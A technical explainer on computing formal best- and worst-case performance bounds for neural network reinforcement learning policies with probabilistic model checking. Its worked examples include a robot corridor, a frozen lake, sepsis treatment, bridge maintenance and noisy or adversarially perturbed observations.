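# Formal best- and worst-case performance bounds for neural network reinforcement learning policies

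## What is being bounded, and the concepts needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks its next action based on what it currently observes. Today this rule is usually a neural network. Formal performance bounds are limits on how well and how badly such a network can do at a task. Probabilistic model checking calculates these bounds from a mathematical model of the environment. Two widely used programs for it are PRISM and Storm.

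Anyone who wants to let a trained network drive a taxi, steer a robot or recommend a drug dose has to know how often it will fail. A high reward in training does not show this. Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that a reward function can penalise collisions but only trades them off against progress. It cannot enforce a requirement such as "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way".

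### Why test runs are not enough

Running the network many times and counting the failures works well for common failures, but rare ones take a great many runs to measure, and seeing no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), an audit of tool-use tasks for software agents, includes a case where the true probability was known. One kind of success had a probability of exactly 1/70, and 256 independent runs produced none. This was unlikely but not extraordinary, since (69/70)^256 is about 2.5 percent. Resampling the observed runs, a common way to get an error band, could not reveal an event that none of the runs contained. A Wilson interval, which is a confidence interval that remains reasonable for proportions near zero, had an upper limit of about 1.48 percent, just high enough to include the true value of 1.43 percent.

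A rule of thumb gives the number of runs such evidence requires. If the true failure probability is p, then S independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^S. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/S, the "rule of three" that *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses to plan its sample sizes. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that failures occur less than 1 percent of the time. A claim of less than one in a million would take three million such runs. This difficulty has long been known in software reliability, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on it. In reinforcement learning, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that plain random sampling, which it guessed was used in perhaps 99 percent of the field's literature, was bound to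 be inadequate for highly reliable systems. Researchers have since built methods that need fewer runs, such as the one in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), but these methods still produce estimates.

In some settings, nobody can do the runs. A hospital cannot try out a sepsis policy on patients to see how many die, so researchers estimate its value from the records of patients whom doctors treated differently. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, objects that these estimates have variance and no formal guarantee, and instead computes the probabilities on a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The result is exact for the model, but the model may not represent patients accurately.

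Varying inputs cause a different problem, which more test runs do not solve. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which presents a tool that connects trained networks to Storm, gives the example of a taxi without an exact fuel sensor. If the gauge cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the network, which learned on exact levels, may receive any of the three numbers, and its action may depend on which one it receives. To average over test runs, a tester has to assume how often each misreading occurs, which is often unknown. The tester can avoid this assumption by collecting every action the network might take in each situation and finding the best and worst results that any choice among those actions can give.

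### A corridor, and the model of it

As an example, a robot has to pass two stages of a corridor to reach a goal. In each stage it chooses one of three actions. Action a succeeds with probability 0.95, b with 0.8 and c with 0.5. A successful action moves the robot from the first stage to the second, or from the second stage to the goal. If the action fails, the robot crashes and the run ends.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each action:

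M = (S, s₀, Act, P)

Here S is the finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, and Act is the set of actions, of which Act(s) are available in state s. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The corridor has four states: stage 1 (the initial state), stage 2, goal and crash. Two of its transition probabilities are P(stage 1, a, stage 2) = 0.95 and P(stage 1, a, crash) = 0.05. The robot never leaves goal or crash once it gets there. In larger models, a state is a list of variables, called features, such as position or fuel level, and the network takes their values as input.

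An MDP leaves open which action the agent takes. A policy closes that gap by assigning one available action to each state:

π: S → Act, with π(s) ∈ Act(s)

The model checking literature has several other words for a policy. *The P operator*, a page of the PRISM software manual, lists "strategy", "scheduler" and "adversary".

Once a policy has fixed every choice of action, only chance is left, and what remains of the MDP is the induced Markov chain:

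P^π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′)

For a network that always picks a, this chain moves from stage 1 to stage 2 with probability 0.95, from stage 2 to the goal with probability 0.95, and to crash otherwise. The quantity of interest is usually a reachability probability, the probability of ever entering a given set of states G:

Pr^π(F G) = the probability of all paths s₀ s₁ s₂ … on which some sᵢ lies in G

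The always-a network reaches the goal with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. It crashes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. These probabilities add up to 1 because every run ends at the goal or in a crash.

The F in the formula belongs to probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the language in which users write such properties for a model checker. It stands for "eventually": a path fulfils F φ if φ holds in some state of the path. (Many papers write ◇φ.) The other operator that matters here is "until". A path fulfils φ U ψ if ψ holds in some state of the path and φ holds in every state before it, which makes "eventually" the special case true U φ. Both operators can carry a step limit. F≤k φ requires φ to hold within k transitions, and φ U≤k ψ requires the same of ψ, with φ holding up to then. *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) treats the version without a limit as the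 case k = ∞. For the always-a network the values are easy to check by hand:

| Property | Meaning in the corridor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | the robot ever reaches the goal | 0.9025 |
| F≤1 goal | it reaches the goal within one step | 0 |
| F≤2 goal | it reaches the goal within two steps | 0.9025 |
| F crash | it ever crashes | 0.0975 |
| (not stage 2) U crash | it crashes before entering stage 2 | 0.05 |
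| (not crash) U goal | it reaches the goal without crashing first | 0.9025 |

A requirement adds a threshold. For example, P≥0.9 [F goal] requires the robot to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. The always-a network narrowly meets this requirement but fails P≥0.95 [F goal]. Storm solves for such probabilities on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, instead of estimating them by simulation.

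### Sets of actions

Now suppose that the robot's camera blurs in the second stage, so that the network might pick either a or b there. A permissive policy describes this situation by giving each state a set of allowed actions, its action set:

τ: S → 2^Act, with τ(s) a non-empty subset of Act(s)

2^Act is the set of all subsets of Act. In the example, τ(stage 1) = {a} and τ(stage 2) = {a, b}. An ordinary policy is the special case in which every set has exactly one member. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) defines "policy" in the wider, set-valued sense.

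A compliant policy is any policy that always picks from the action sets:

π(s) ∈ τ(s) for every state s

With the blurred camera, two such policies are "a, then a" and "a, then b". A compliant policy may also choose randomly among the allowed actions, or base its choice on what happened earlier in the run. This matters for a faulty sensor, whose errors may differ from one reading to the next.

The induced MDP is the part of the original MDP that the agent can reach by taking only allowed actions:

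M^τ = M with τ(s) in place of Act(s), and without the states that no allowed action ever leads to

The probabilities P(s, a, s′) do not change. In the example, action c is removed from both stages and b from the first. Because a choice of actions can remain, as in stage 2, M^τ is generally not a Markov chain, and it has a separate reachability probability for each compliant policy.

A permissive policy is easy to confuse with a stochastic one, which picks actions at random with known probabilities, for example a nine times in ten and b otherwise. Gross and Spieker (2024) show how the two are related in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They build the induced MDP from all actions to which the network gives a nonzero probability, then weight each action by that probability, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain with one exact value. A permissive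 policy doesn't specify these probabilities, so it has a range of values.

The ends of that range are the best-case and worst-case values. Which end is which depends on the property. For something desirable, such as reaching the goal,

best = max Pr^π(F goal), worst = min Pr^π(F goal),

and for an unsafe event the roles switch:

best = min Pr^π(F crash), worst = max Pr^π(F crash),

where π ranges over all compliant policies. A user who asks PRISM or Storm for the maximal probability of a crash (Pmax in their notation) is thus asking for the worst case. The difference between the two values is the gap. In the corridor, whatever is best for the goal is also best for avoiding a crash, because there is no third way for a run to end. Give the robot a fourth action, "wait", and this breaks down: a robot that waits forever has a crash probability of 0, the best possible, and a goal probability of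 0, the worst possible. Bounds for two properties may therefore come from two quite different policies.

The worst case can serve as a performance guarantee. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses it to give guarantees for controllers written by language models. If the worst case over the allowed actions meets the threshold, so does every controller that keeps to those actions, including controllers that use memory or randomness.

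The idea of allowing several actions at once began with parity games, a kind of two-player game without chance, before it was used on neural networks. According to *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012), the first permissive strategies were single winning strategies that covered the behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, then measured how permissive a strategy is by the moves it blocks. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, extended the idea to systems with chance, using the name "multi-strategy" and penalties for each forbidden action. Gross and colleagues applied this notion to trained networks.

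### Two kinds of interval

Papers in this area report pairs of numbers labeled "lower" and "upper" or "minimum" and "maximum", but the pairs do not all mean the same thing.

One kind of interval spans the values of different policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. The players have a choice only when the die shows a basket, and then they may pick any fruit that is left. Storm computes that a game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, and each end of this interval is the exact value for some way of choosing fruit. The players may use every available action, so this is the widest interval that any choice of action sets could produce. The best and worst case under a permissive policy form the same kind of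 interval over fewer policies.

The other kind encloses a single number that the solver does not know exactly. The highest probability of winning Orchard is 0.6314, but when Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision setting from one in a million to 0.1, the program returned 0.5815. The game and the players were the same in both runs, so the difference came only from the precision setting. Some algorithms return a lower and an upper estimate of the value. These are sound bounds if, given the model, the true value provably lies between them. For a variant of Orchard in which the players see which types of fruit remain but not how many pieces, Storm's two estimates agree to five decimal places, at 0.63135. Other methods start from a coarse model and refine it to narrow the range that contains the unknown probability.

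The difference determines how a user can narrow a wide interval. More computation narrows an enclosure, in principle to a point, but does not narrow a range over policies. If the blurred camera really can make the network pick b in the second stage, the gap stays until someone fixes the camera or forbids the action. Neither interval is a confidence interval of the kind computed from test runs, which can miss the true value because of an unlucky sample.

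Both kinds can occur in one result. Arya and colleagues take the worst case over all allowed actions, and PRISM then computes a lower and an upper bound on that worst case. They accept a controller only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.8. A controller would pass if the bounds were 0.81 and 0.82, but not yet if they were 0.79 and 0.81, even if the true worst case is 0.805. The sensible response is then to compute for longer before changing the controller.

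## Building the model of a trained policy and computing its exact value

A network that always picks the same action in a given state has one exact value for each property. Computing this value takes four steps: write the environment as an MDP, label the states that matter, state the property, and build the Markov chain that the network induces.

### The environment, its labels and the property

PRISM and Storm both read models in the PRISM language. The corridor takes ten lines:

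```
mdp
module corridor
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0: stage 1, 1: stage 2, 2: goal, 3: crash
  [a]   s<2  -> 0.95:(s'=s+1) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [b]   s<2  -> 0.8:(s'=s+1) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [c]   s<2  -> 0.5:(s'=s+1) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  [end] s>=2 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "goal" = s=2;
label "crash" = s=3;
```

The variable s holds the current state. Each line that begins with an action name in square brackets is a command. According to the PRISM manual page *Commands*, a command consists of a guard and one or more updates. The guard is a condition on the current state, and each update sets the next state, written s', and has a probability. The first command makes action a available in both stages (s<2). This action moves the robot one state further with probability 0.95 and into the crash state with probability 0.05. The commands for a, b and c have the same guard, which leaves the choice between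 them open. The last command keeps the robot where it is once the run is over.

The final two lines define labels, which name sets of states in PRISM so that properties can refer to them. For example, a user can enter P=? [F "crash"] to compute the probability of ever crashing.

In larger models, the variables in the file can differ from the network's inputs. The network in the sepsis study reads 47 measurements per patient, such as age and blood pressure. Writing all 47 as variables produces files of several gigabytes, too large for the model checkers to load, so Gross numbered the 717 states instead. COOL-MC looks up the 47 measurements whenever it passes a state to the network, and it uses the same lookup to attach labels. The label "high_sofa", for example, marks states whose SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, is in the top quarter. One of the 717 states is an artificial initial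 state that leads to each patient condition as often as hospitals admitted patients in that condition, so a survival probability from this state is an average over all incoming patients.

COOL-MC can turn a PRISM file into a training environment, but the network may also have learned in another environment, such as one from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks. Gross and colleagues assume no formal relation between that environment and the PRISM model, so the user has to make sure that the PRISM file describes the task the network learned.

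### Querying the network state by state

One could build the whole MDP and then delete every action that the network does not take. COOL-MC instead grows the chain from the initial state:

1. Put the initial state on a list of states to visit.
2. Take a state s from the list, feed its features to the network, and read off the action π(s).
3. Add the transitions P(s, π(s), s′) of this action to the chain, and ignore all other actions.
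4. Put every next state that is new on the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty, then hand the chain to Storm.

For the always-a network, the first query is in stage 1. The network returns a, so stage 2 and the crash state are added to the chain. The second query, in stage 2, adds the goal. The finished chain has all four states but only 6 of the MDP's 14 transitions.

Storm then finds the probability x(s) of reaching the target set G from each state s by solving a system of linear equations:

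x(s) = 1 if s is in G

x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to G

x(s) = Σ P^π(s, s′) · x(s′) over all next states s′, otherwise

In the corridor, x(stage 2) = 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95 and x(stage 1) = 0.95 · 0.95 = 0.9025, which matches the earlier hand calculation.

How much smaller the chain is than the MDP depends on the task. The taxi model of Gross and colleagues has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, while the chain for a trained network has 252 states and 507 transitions. In a 2026 study of bridge maintenance, Gross reduced an MDP with 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions to a chain with 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. In the sepsis model, the network can reach all 717 states, and only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045.

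The model's size also depends on the property, because construction can stop wherever the property is already decided. The bridge chain needs 27,856 states to check whether a bridge ever fails, but only 5,174 to check whether one ever gets into poor condition, because states after that point can be left out.

Nearly all the computing time goes into building the chain. For a simplified version of the Atari game James Bond, Gross and colleagues report that building the 159,744-state chain took 1,997 seconds and checking it took 0.28 seconds.

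The procedure works for any network architecture because it uses only the network's action for a given state. Rearranging the weights without changing the function they compute therefore has no effect on the result. Other methods translate the weights into mathematical constraints, which limits them to certain kinds of network, and Gross and Spieker note that these methods scale badly with the number of layers and neurons. In this procedure, a larger network only makes each query slower.

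This method requires states and actions to be discrete, since the list in step 4 would otherwise never end, and the action may depend only on the current state. A network that stores information about earlier observations meets the second requirement only if the model's state includes that information, which multiplies the number of states.

### When the network picks an unavailable action

A policy, by definition, picks an available action. A network has one output for every action in the model and usually selects the action with the largest output, even if that action is unavailable in the current state. If the selected action is unavailable, COOL-MC substitutes the available action whose name comes first alphabetically. Gross states this rule in the study of networks whose weights a language model wrote.

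This changes the policy under verification. Suppose a defect makes action a unavailable in stage 2 of the corridor, and the always-a network still outputs a there. COOL-MC substitutes b, and the probability of reaching the goal becomes 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If action b were named "forward" in the PRISM file, c would come first alphabetically, and the probability would be 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, even though the network and the corridor's dynamics are the same.

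In the bridge study, the network chooses one of four measures each year for each of three bridges: nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement. The measures cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units, from a budget of 10 that is refilled every four years. If a combination exceeds the remaining budget, the substitution replaces it with the alphabetically first combination, which is to do nothing on all three bridges and is always affordable. The network's most frequent choice, in 33.6 percent of the states, costs 4 units. After two such years only 2 units remain, so choosing it a third time before the refill would trigger the substitution.

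The deployed controller has to make the same substitution, or the computed value will be that of a different policy. A stricter model would go to a labelled error state whenever the network chooses an unavailable action, and Storm could then compute the probability that this ever happens.

### The frozen lake

Gross and colleagues tested the procedure on a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to reach a Frisbee. The lake is a grid of sixteen squares, numbered row by row from 0 to 15. Four of them are holes, and the Frisbee lies on the last:

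```
  0      1      2      3
  4     hole    6     hole
  8      9     10     hole
 hole   13     14     Frisbee
```

The ice is slippery, so the agent has a one-third chance of moving in the direction it chose and a one-third chance of sliding in each of the two perpendicular directions.

The network trained for 100,000 episodes in OpenAI Gym. Storm then computed the probability of reaching the Frisbee from every square, and a heat map showed the dangerous squares. From the start, the agent reaches square 9 with probability 1, so it had learned to allow for the ice. It falls into the water only from square 6, when it chooses "left" and does move left into the hole at square 5. It gets to square 6 after slipping at square 9, where it chooses "down" but can slide to square 10, which lowers its probability of reaching the Frisbee to 0.76. Overall, the probability of ending in the water is 0.18.

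These figures can be checked by hand. They fit a policy that goes down from 9 and 14, left from 10 and 6, and right from 13. From the squares above and to the left of 9, the agent always comes back to 9 without risk, so all of these squares have the same value as 9, and the equations are:

x(9) = ⅓ x(13) + ⅓ x(9) + ⅓ x(10)

x(10) = ⅓ x(9) + ⅓ x(6) + ⅓ x(14)

x(6) = ⅓ · 0 + ⅓ x(9) + ⅓ x(10)

x(13) = ⅓ x(14) + ⅓ x(9) + ⅓ x(13)

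x(14) = ⅓ x(14) + ⅓ x(13) + ⅓ · 1

The solution is x(9) = 14/17, x(10) = 13/17, x(6) = 9/17, x(13) = 15/17 and x(14) = 16/17. From the start, the agent reaches the Frisbee with probability 14/17, or about 0.82, and falls into the water with probability 3/17, or about 0.18. The value from square 10 is 13/17, shown as 0.76 in the heat map. Unlike in the corridor, the agent can return to a square it has left, so the values depend on each other and must be solved together.

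The same network looked much worse during training. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each Frisbee and nothing otherwise, and its best average reward over 100 consecutive episodes was 0.56. Exploration probably explains part of the difference, since the agent picked at least one action in ten at random throughout training.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action and then draws one. Write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. Each transition of the chain is then an average over the actions:

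P^π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), over all actions a with π(a | s) > 0

In Gross and Spieker's example of a single transition, a network picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving there. In the corridor, a network that picks action a with probability 0.9 and action b with probability 0.1 gets through a stage with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935, and through both stages with probability of about 0.874.

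For such networks, COOL-MC originally took a shortcut and followed only the most likely action in each state. In the corridor this would give 0.9025 instead of 0.874. Gross and Spieker measured the effect of this shortcut on three tasks. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road full of cars. In Crazy Climber, a climber scales a wall while objects fall from above. In Avoidance, an agent on a grid dodges two moving obstacles. They trained a network for each task with PPO, a common training algorithm, and compared the shortcut's result with that of the network's exact chain and with the maximal probability over all policies of the MDP.

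| Task and property | Calculation | States | Transitions | Probability | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | likeliest action | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| | exact chain | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 |
| | whole MDP | 496 | 2,800 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Freeway: turn back to the start | likeliest action | 21 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| | exact chain | 272 | 1,120 | 1.0 | 6 |
| | whole MDP | 272 | 1,552 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
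| Crazy Climber: ever collide | likeliest action | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.0 | 146 |
| | exact chain | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.0 | 1,313 |
| | whole MDP | 40,960 | 385,024 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Avoidance: collide in under 100 steps | likeliest action | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| | exact chain | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 |
| | whole MDP | 15,625 | 1,529,185 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The shortcut agrees with the exact chain in three cases but fails in Crazy Climber, where it gives a collision probability of 0 although the real policy's is 1. The most likely action is always safe, so the chain that follows only these actions contains no collision. The real policy occasionally takes another action. Since the property has no step limit, even a tiny recurring risk makes an eventual collision certain. If the climber takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 in every step, the probability of a collision is 1.5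 percent within 15 steps and 63 percent within 1,000 steps, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of steps grows.

The value of 1.0 is correct, but it does not distinguish a fall after ten steps from one after ten million. A property with a step limit, such as F≤1000 collision, would. The value of 0.0 is correct for a different policy, in which the deployed program always takes the most likely action instead of sampling one. The shortcut computes that policy's value exactly. Checking such a network therefore requires knowing how the deployed program will turn the network's outputs into actions.

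Randomness also removes most of the benefit of building only the reachable part. In all four comparisons, the exact chain has as many states as the whole MDP. Networks of this kind usually give every action a nonzero probability, so every state that any policy can reach is reachable. The chain has fewer transitions because it merges transitions from different actions that lead to the same next state, but it takes far longer to build. In Crazy Climber, building and checking the chain took 1,313 seconds for 40,960 states, or about 32 milliseconds per state, while the calculation on the whole MDP, which doesn't query the network, took 0.4 seconds.

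### The full range as a yardstick

The calculation on the whole MDP is fast, but it covers all policies of the original MDP rather than the network's alone. It gives one end of the full range, either the minimal or the maximal value over those policies. This is still useful for judging the network's own value. In Freeway, some policy gets the chicken across with certainty, so the network's 0.7 leaves room for improvement. In the corridor, the full range for the probability of reaching the goal runs from 0.25 (always c) to 0.9025 (always a), so no policy can meet a requirement of 0.95 and retraining would not help.

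For the frozen lake, Gross gives 0.822 as the maximal probability of reaching the Frisbee, in a model where the intended move succeeds with probability 0.33. The five equations give the same value when the intended move has probability 0.33 and each slide 0.335, instead of one third each. The 2022 network was therefore already optimal, and its seemingly high 18 percent risk of drowning comes from the ice.

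For sepsis treatment, Gross found that the survival probability in the model ranges from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best. A policy with a survival rate of 80 percent would therefore achieve only about two thirds of the possible improvement over the worst policy, (0.80 − 0.633) / (0.8751 − 0.633) ≈ 0.69. The trained network reached the maximum of 0.8751. Its training makes this less surprising, because the network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and during further training a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

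The same calculation shows how much harm is unavoidable in the model and so should not be blamed on the network. Under any policy, at least 44.28 percent of patients enter a state of severe organ failure, and at least 52.74 percent enter one with low blood pressure.

A network can achieve an optimal value for the wrong reasons. Gross also ranked the 47 measurements by their influence on the network's choice. In 93.4 percent of the states, the most influential was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The network seems to have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This works in the model, where past doses and condition are correlated, but might fail where they are not. The patient records date from 2001 to 2012, and the creators of the underlying benchmark warn against using it to guide medical practice.

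In the bridge study, the trained network falls short of the optimum. Over a 20-year planning period, the probability that at least one of the three bridges fails is 0.0355 under the network's policy and 0 under the best possible policy, so the failures in the model are clearly due to the network's policy. Gross constructed most of the transition probabilities instead of estimating them from inspection records, so that figure does not describe real bridges. A failure probability of 0 is achievable partly because a neglected bridge in the model loses at most one level a year on a ten-level scale, and timely repairs can prevent failure.

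To find a cause, Gross gave the network false information and built the chain again. A function μ replaces the true features with false ones, so the network's action in state s is π(μ(s)), but the transitions are still those of the true state s. Each state still has only one action, so the result is again a Markov chain with one exact value. When the year given to the network was always one of the last four in the planning period, the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.07535. Gross concludes that the network had learned to save on repairs towards the end, when further decay will no longer make a bridge fail within the 20 years. When the network received the condition of the first bridge on a scale of only three levels, the failure probability hardly changed (0.03542 instead of 0.03547), so a rough inspection of that bridge would be enough for this policy.

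The maximal probability is also a useful benchmark for networks that were never trained. In the weight-writing study, Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small policy networks directly as numbers. They received the PRISM file, the property and a description of the task, which was the frozen lake, a taxi that has to complete two jobs, or a simplified stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network that the pipeline accepted came within 0.0001 of the maximal probability. However, the models are small, with at most 16,496 states, and the frozen lake is so well known that the language models may have seen solutions to it.

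Gross compared these probabilities with a simpler measure, accuracy, which is the share of states in which the network picks an action that an optimal policy could also pick. The two can differ widely. Two of the taxi networks had an accuracy of only 39 percent and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states where they did no harm. A stricter requirement was that the taxi finish both jobs and until then never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1 at an accuracy of 37.9 percent. The language model then corrected the network's mistakes from a list, which raised its accuracy to 98.4 percent but lowered the probability to 0. Accuracy counts every state equally, but a single wrong action can ruin every run if all runs pass through that state. After the language model was told the computed probability,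 it took one more attempt to restore the probability to 1.

Even a success probability of 1 applies only to the task specified in the property. Gross took the six taxi networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Those two went wrong only after the second job, when the original property was already satisfied and the earlier check had stopped.

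## Deciding which actions each state must allow

A network's performance has one exact value only if the user knows which action the network will take in every state. Otherwise, each state needs a set of allowed actions, and the best- and worst-case values are only as reliable as these sets. There are four common reasons to allow several actions in a state: the deployed system cannot read a feature exactly, noise or an attacker changes the observation, several actions are almost equally good, or the network chooses at random.

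### Too many actions are safe, too few are not

Let R(s) be the set of actions that the deployed system could actually take in state s. The bounds are valid if

τ(s) ⊇ R(s) for every state s that the system can reach.

Under this condition, the system's real behaviour is one of the compliant policies, so its value lies between their lowest and highest values. Allowing unnecessary actions only adds compliant policies. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) notes that extra options cannot raise the minimum, because the former worst choice is still available. They cannot lower the maximum either, because the former best choice also remains. The interval may widen, but it still contains the true value. If an action the system might take is missing in even one reachable state, however, the true value may lie outside the interval.

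The corridor illustrates both errors. Suppose the network always picks action *a* in stage 1. In stage 2, it also receives the brightness of the camera image, a number between 0 and 1. It picks *b* if the brightness is between 0.700 and 0.702, and *a* otherwise. A faulty camera may report any brightness, so the correct set for stage 2 is {*a*, *b*}.

| Action set in stage 2 | Bounds on reaching the goal | Valid? |
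|---|---|---|
| {a}, one action missing | 0.9025 to 0.9025 | no |
| {a, b}, correct | 0.76 to 0.9025 | yes |
| {a, b, c}, one action too many | 0.475 to 0.9025 | yes |

A tester who tries 500 random brightness values has a 37 percent chance of never hitting the narrow window, since 0.998^500 ≈ 0.37. A tester who misses it would enter {a} and report a success probability of exactly 0.9025. If the camera then gets stuck at 0.701, the network picks b every time and the real probability is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the tester would have wrongly approved the robot if the requirement was 0.8.

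A more cautious tester might include c because nobody has ruled it out. If the requirement was 0.7, the robot meets it, but the tester cannot show this with a computed worst case of 0.475. The tester then has to find a tighter set, which takes time but puts nobody at risk.

One input for which the network picks an action is enough to include that action in the set, but excluding an action requires a proof that the network does not pick it for any possible input.

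### A feature that the system cannot read exactly

For the taxi whose fuel gauge cannot tell levels 8, 9 and 10 apart, COOL-MC forms the sets by feature abstraction. Write a state as (q, i), where i is the value of the unreliable feature and q stands for all the others. The user splits the values of i into groups. If K(i) is the group that contains i, then

τ(q, i) = ⋃ {π(q, k)} over all k in K(i).

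The tool computes this set by querying the network once for each value in the group and collecting the resulting actions. Suppose that at some crossroads the taxi network drives north when the fuel level is 9 or 10, but turns east towards the gas station when it is 8. If these three levels form a group, the action set is {north, east} at each of them. Because the tool queries every value, the set contains exactly the actions the network could choose when the gauge may show any of the three.

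The model itself still has separate states for levels 8, 9 and 10, and the tank empties as before. The uncertainty affects only the number that the network receives. (Merging the three states into one would be a coarser approximation, because it would also blur what happens next.)

Feature remapping, the method behind the false year in the bridge study, instead feeds the network a single substitute value μ(i), so the set has only one member:

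τ(q, i) = {π(q, μ(i))}

In the COOL-MC paper, Gross and colleagues describe a remapping that gives the taxi network a fuel level of 6 as input whenever the actual level is from 6 to 10. They used such remappings to find out how trained networks would perform in cars with other tank sizes, and whether a cheaper design with a smaller "virtual" tank would be good enough.

Remapping is the right choice when the user knows which value the deployed system will pass to the network, and feature abstraction is for cases where this is unknown. If μ keeps every value within its group, π(q, μ(i)) is one of the actions in the abstraction's set, so the remapped policy is compliant and its value lies between the abstraction's bounds. For example, μ could represent a gauge that always shows the lowest level in the group. Feature abstraction also covers gauges whose error changes from one reading to the next,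 so its bounds are valid but unnecessarily wide for a gauge with a known, constant error.

A user who groups levels also assumes that the gauge never shows a level from another group. If 8, 9 and 10 form a group, for example, the gauge must never show 7 when the level is 8. A gauge that can be off by one in either direction breaks this assumption. It needs overlapping sets, built from levels 7, 8 and 9 when the true level is 8, and from 8, 9 and 10 when it is 9.

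### Noisy or manipulated observations

These overlapping sets are a special case of a more general definition, in which the observation may differ from the true state by at most a radius ε:

τ(s) = {π(x) : ‖x − s‖ ≤ ε}

The distance ‖x − s‖ is often the largest change in any single feature. The set covers any change of up to ε, whether it comes from sensor noise or a deliberate attacker.

If the features are whole numbers, the user can try every input. Checking a disturbance of one feature takes 2ε + 1 queries per state. If all n features can change at once, it takes (2ε + 1)^n. For a taxi with ten features and ε = 1, that is 3^10 = 59,049 queries per state.

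Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, used sets of this kind to test how robust trained networks are when one feature changes. They call a policy (ε, α)-robust for a property if

|P* − P| ≤ α,

where P is the probability without any disturbance and P* is the worst case over all disturbances up to ε. In their smallest example, the state is a number from 0 to 4, and the undisturbed network never enters state 2. If each reading may be off by one, the maximal probability of entering state 2 is 1, because a single misreading in state 1 is enough to send the agent there.

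They also checked a trained taxi network for undesirable outcomes, such as the taxi driving around forever with a passenger on board after its first job. The probability of this outcome was 0 without disturbance and at most 0.44 if the feature "done" could be off by one. The probability of the same outcome without a passenger stayed at 0, so the network is robust for that property even with α = 0. Disturbing the fuel reading had a much larger effect, raising the probability of running out of fuel with a passenger on board from 0 to 1 when the reading could be off by up to two.

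This guarantee covers every attack within the limits, including those nobody has invented yet. Testing particular attacks gives much weaker evidence. A standard attack method, which computes one false observation for each state, did not change the probability of running out of fuel with a passenger, although the worst-case probability was 1. It also did not change the probability of bankruptcy on a stock-trading task, where the worst-case probability was 0.81.

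Gross and colleagues define the set to include only actions that are available in the true state. A misled network may well pick an unavailable action, because it is responding to a state the system is not in. If the deployed program then substitutes another action, as COOL-MC does, the set should include that substitute too.

#### Continuous features

With continuous features, no list of inputs is complete. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe programs that can treat a whole region of inputs at once. Such a program, a neural network verifier, determines whether any input in the region leads to a certain kind of output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier checks whether any sensor reading within the noise limit makes "forward" the preferred action. To form an action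 set, the user runs the same kind of check for each action a:

A state s must allow action a if there is an x with ‖x − s‖ ≤ ε for which the network's score for a is at least as high as its score for every other action.

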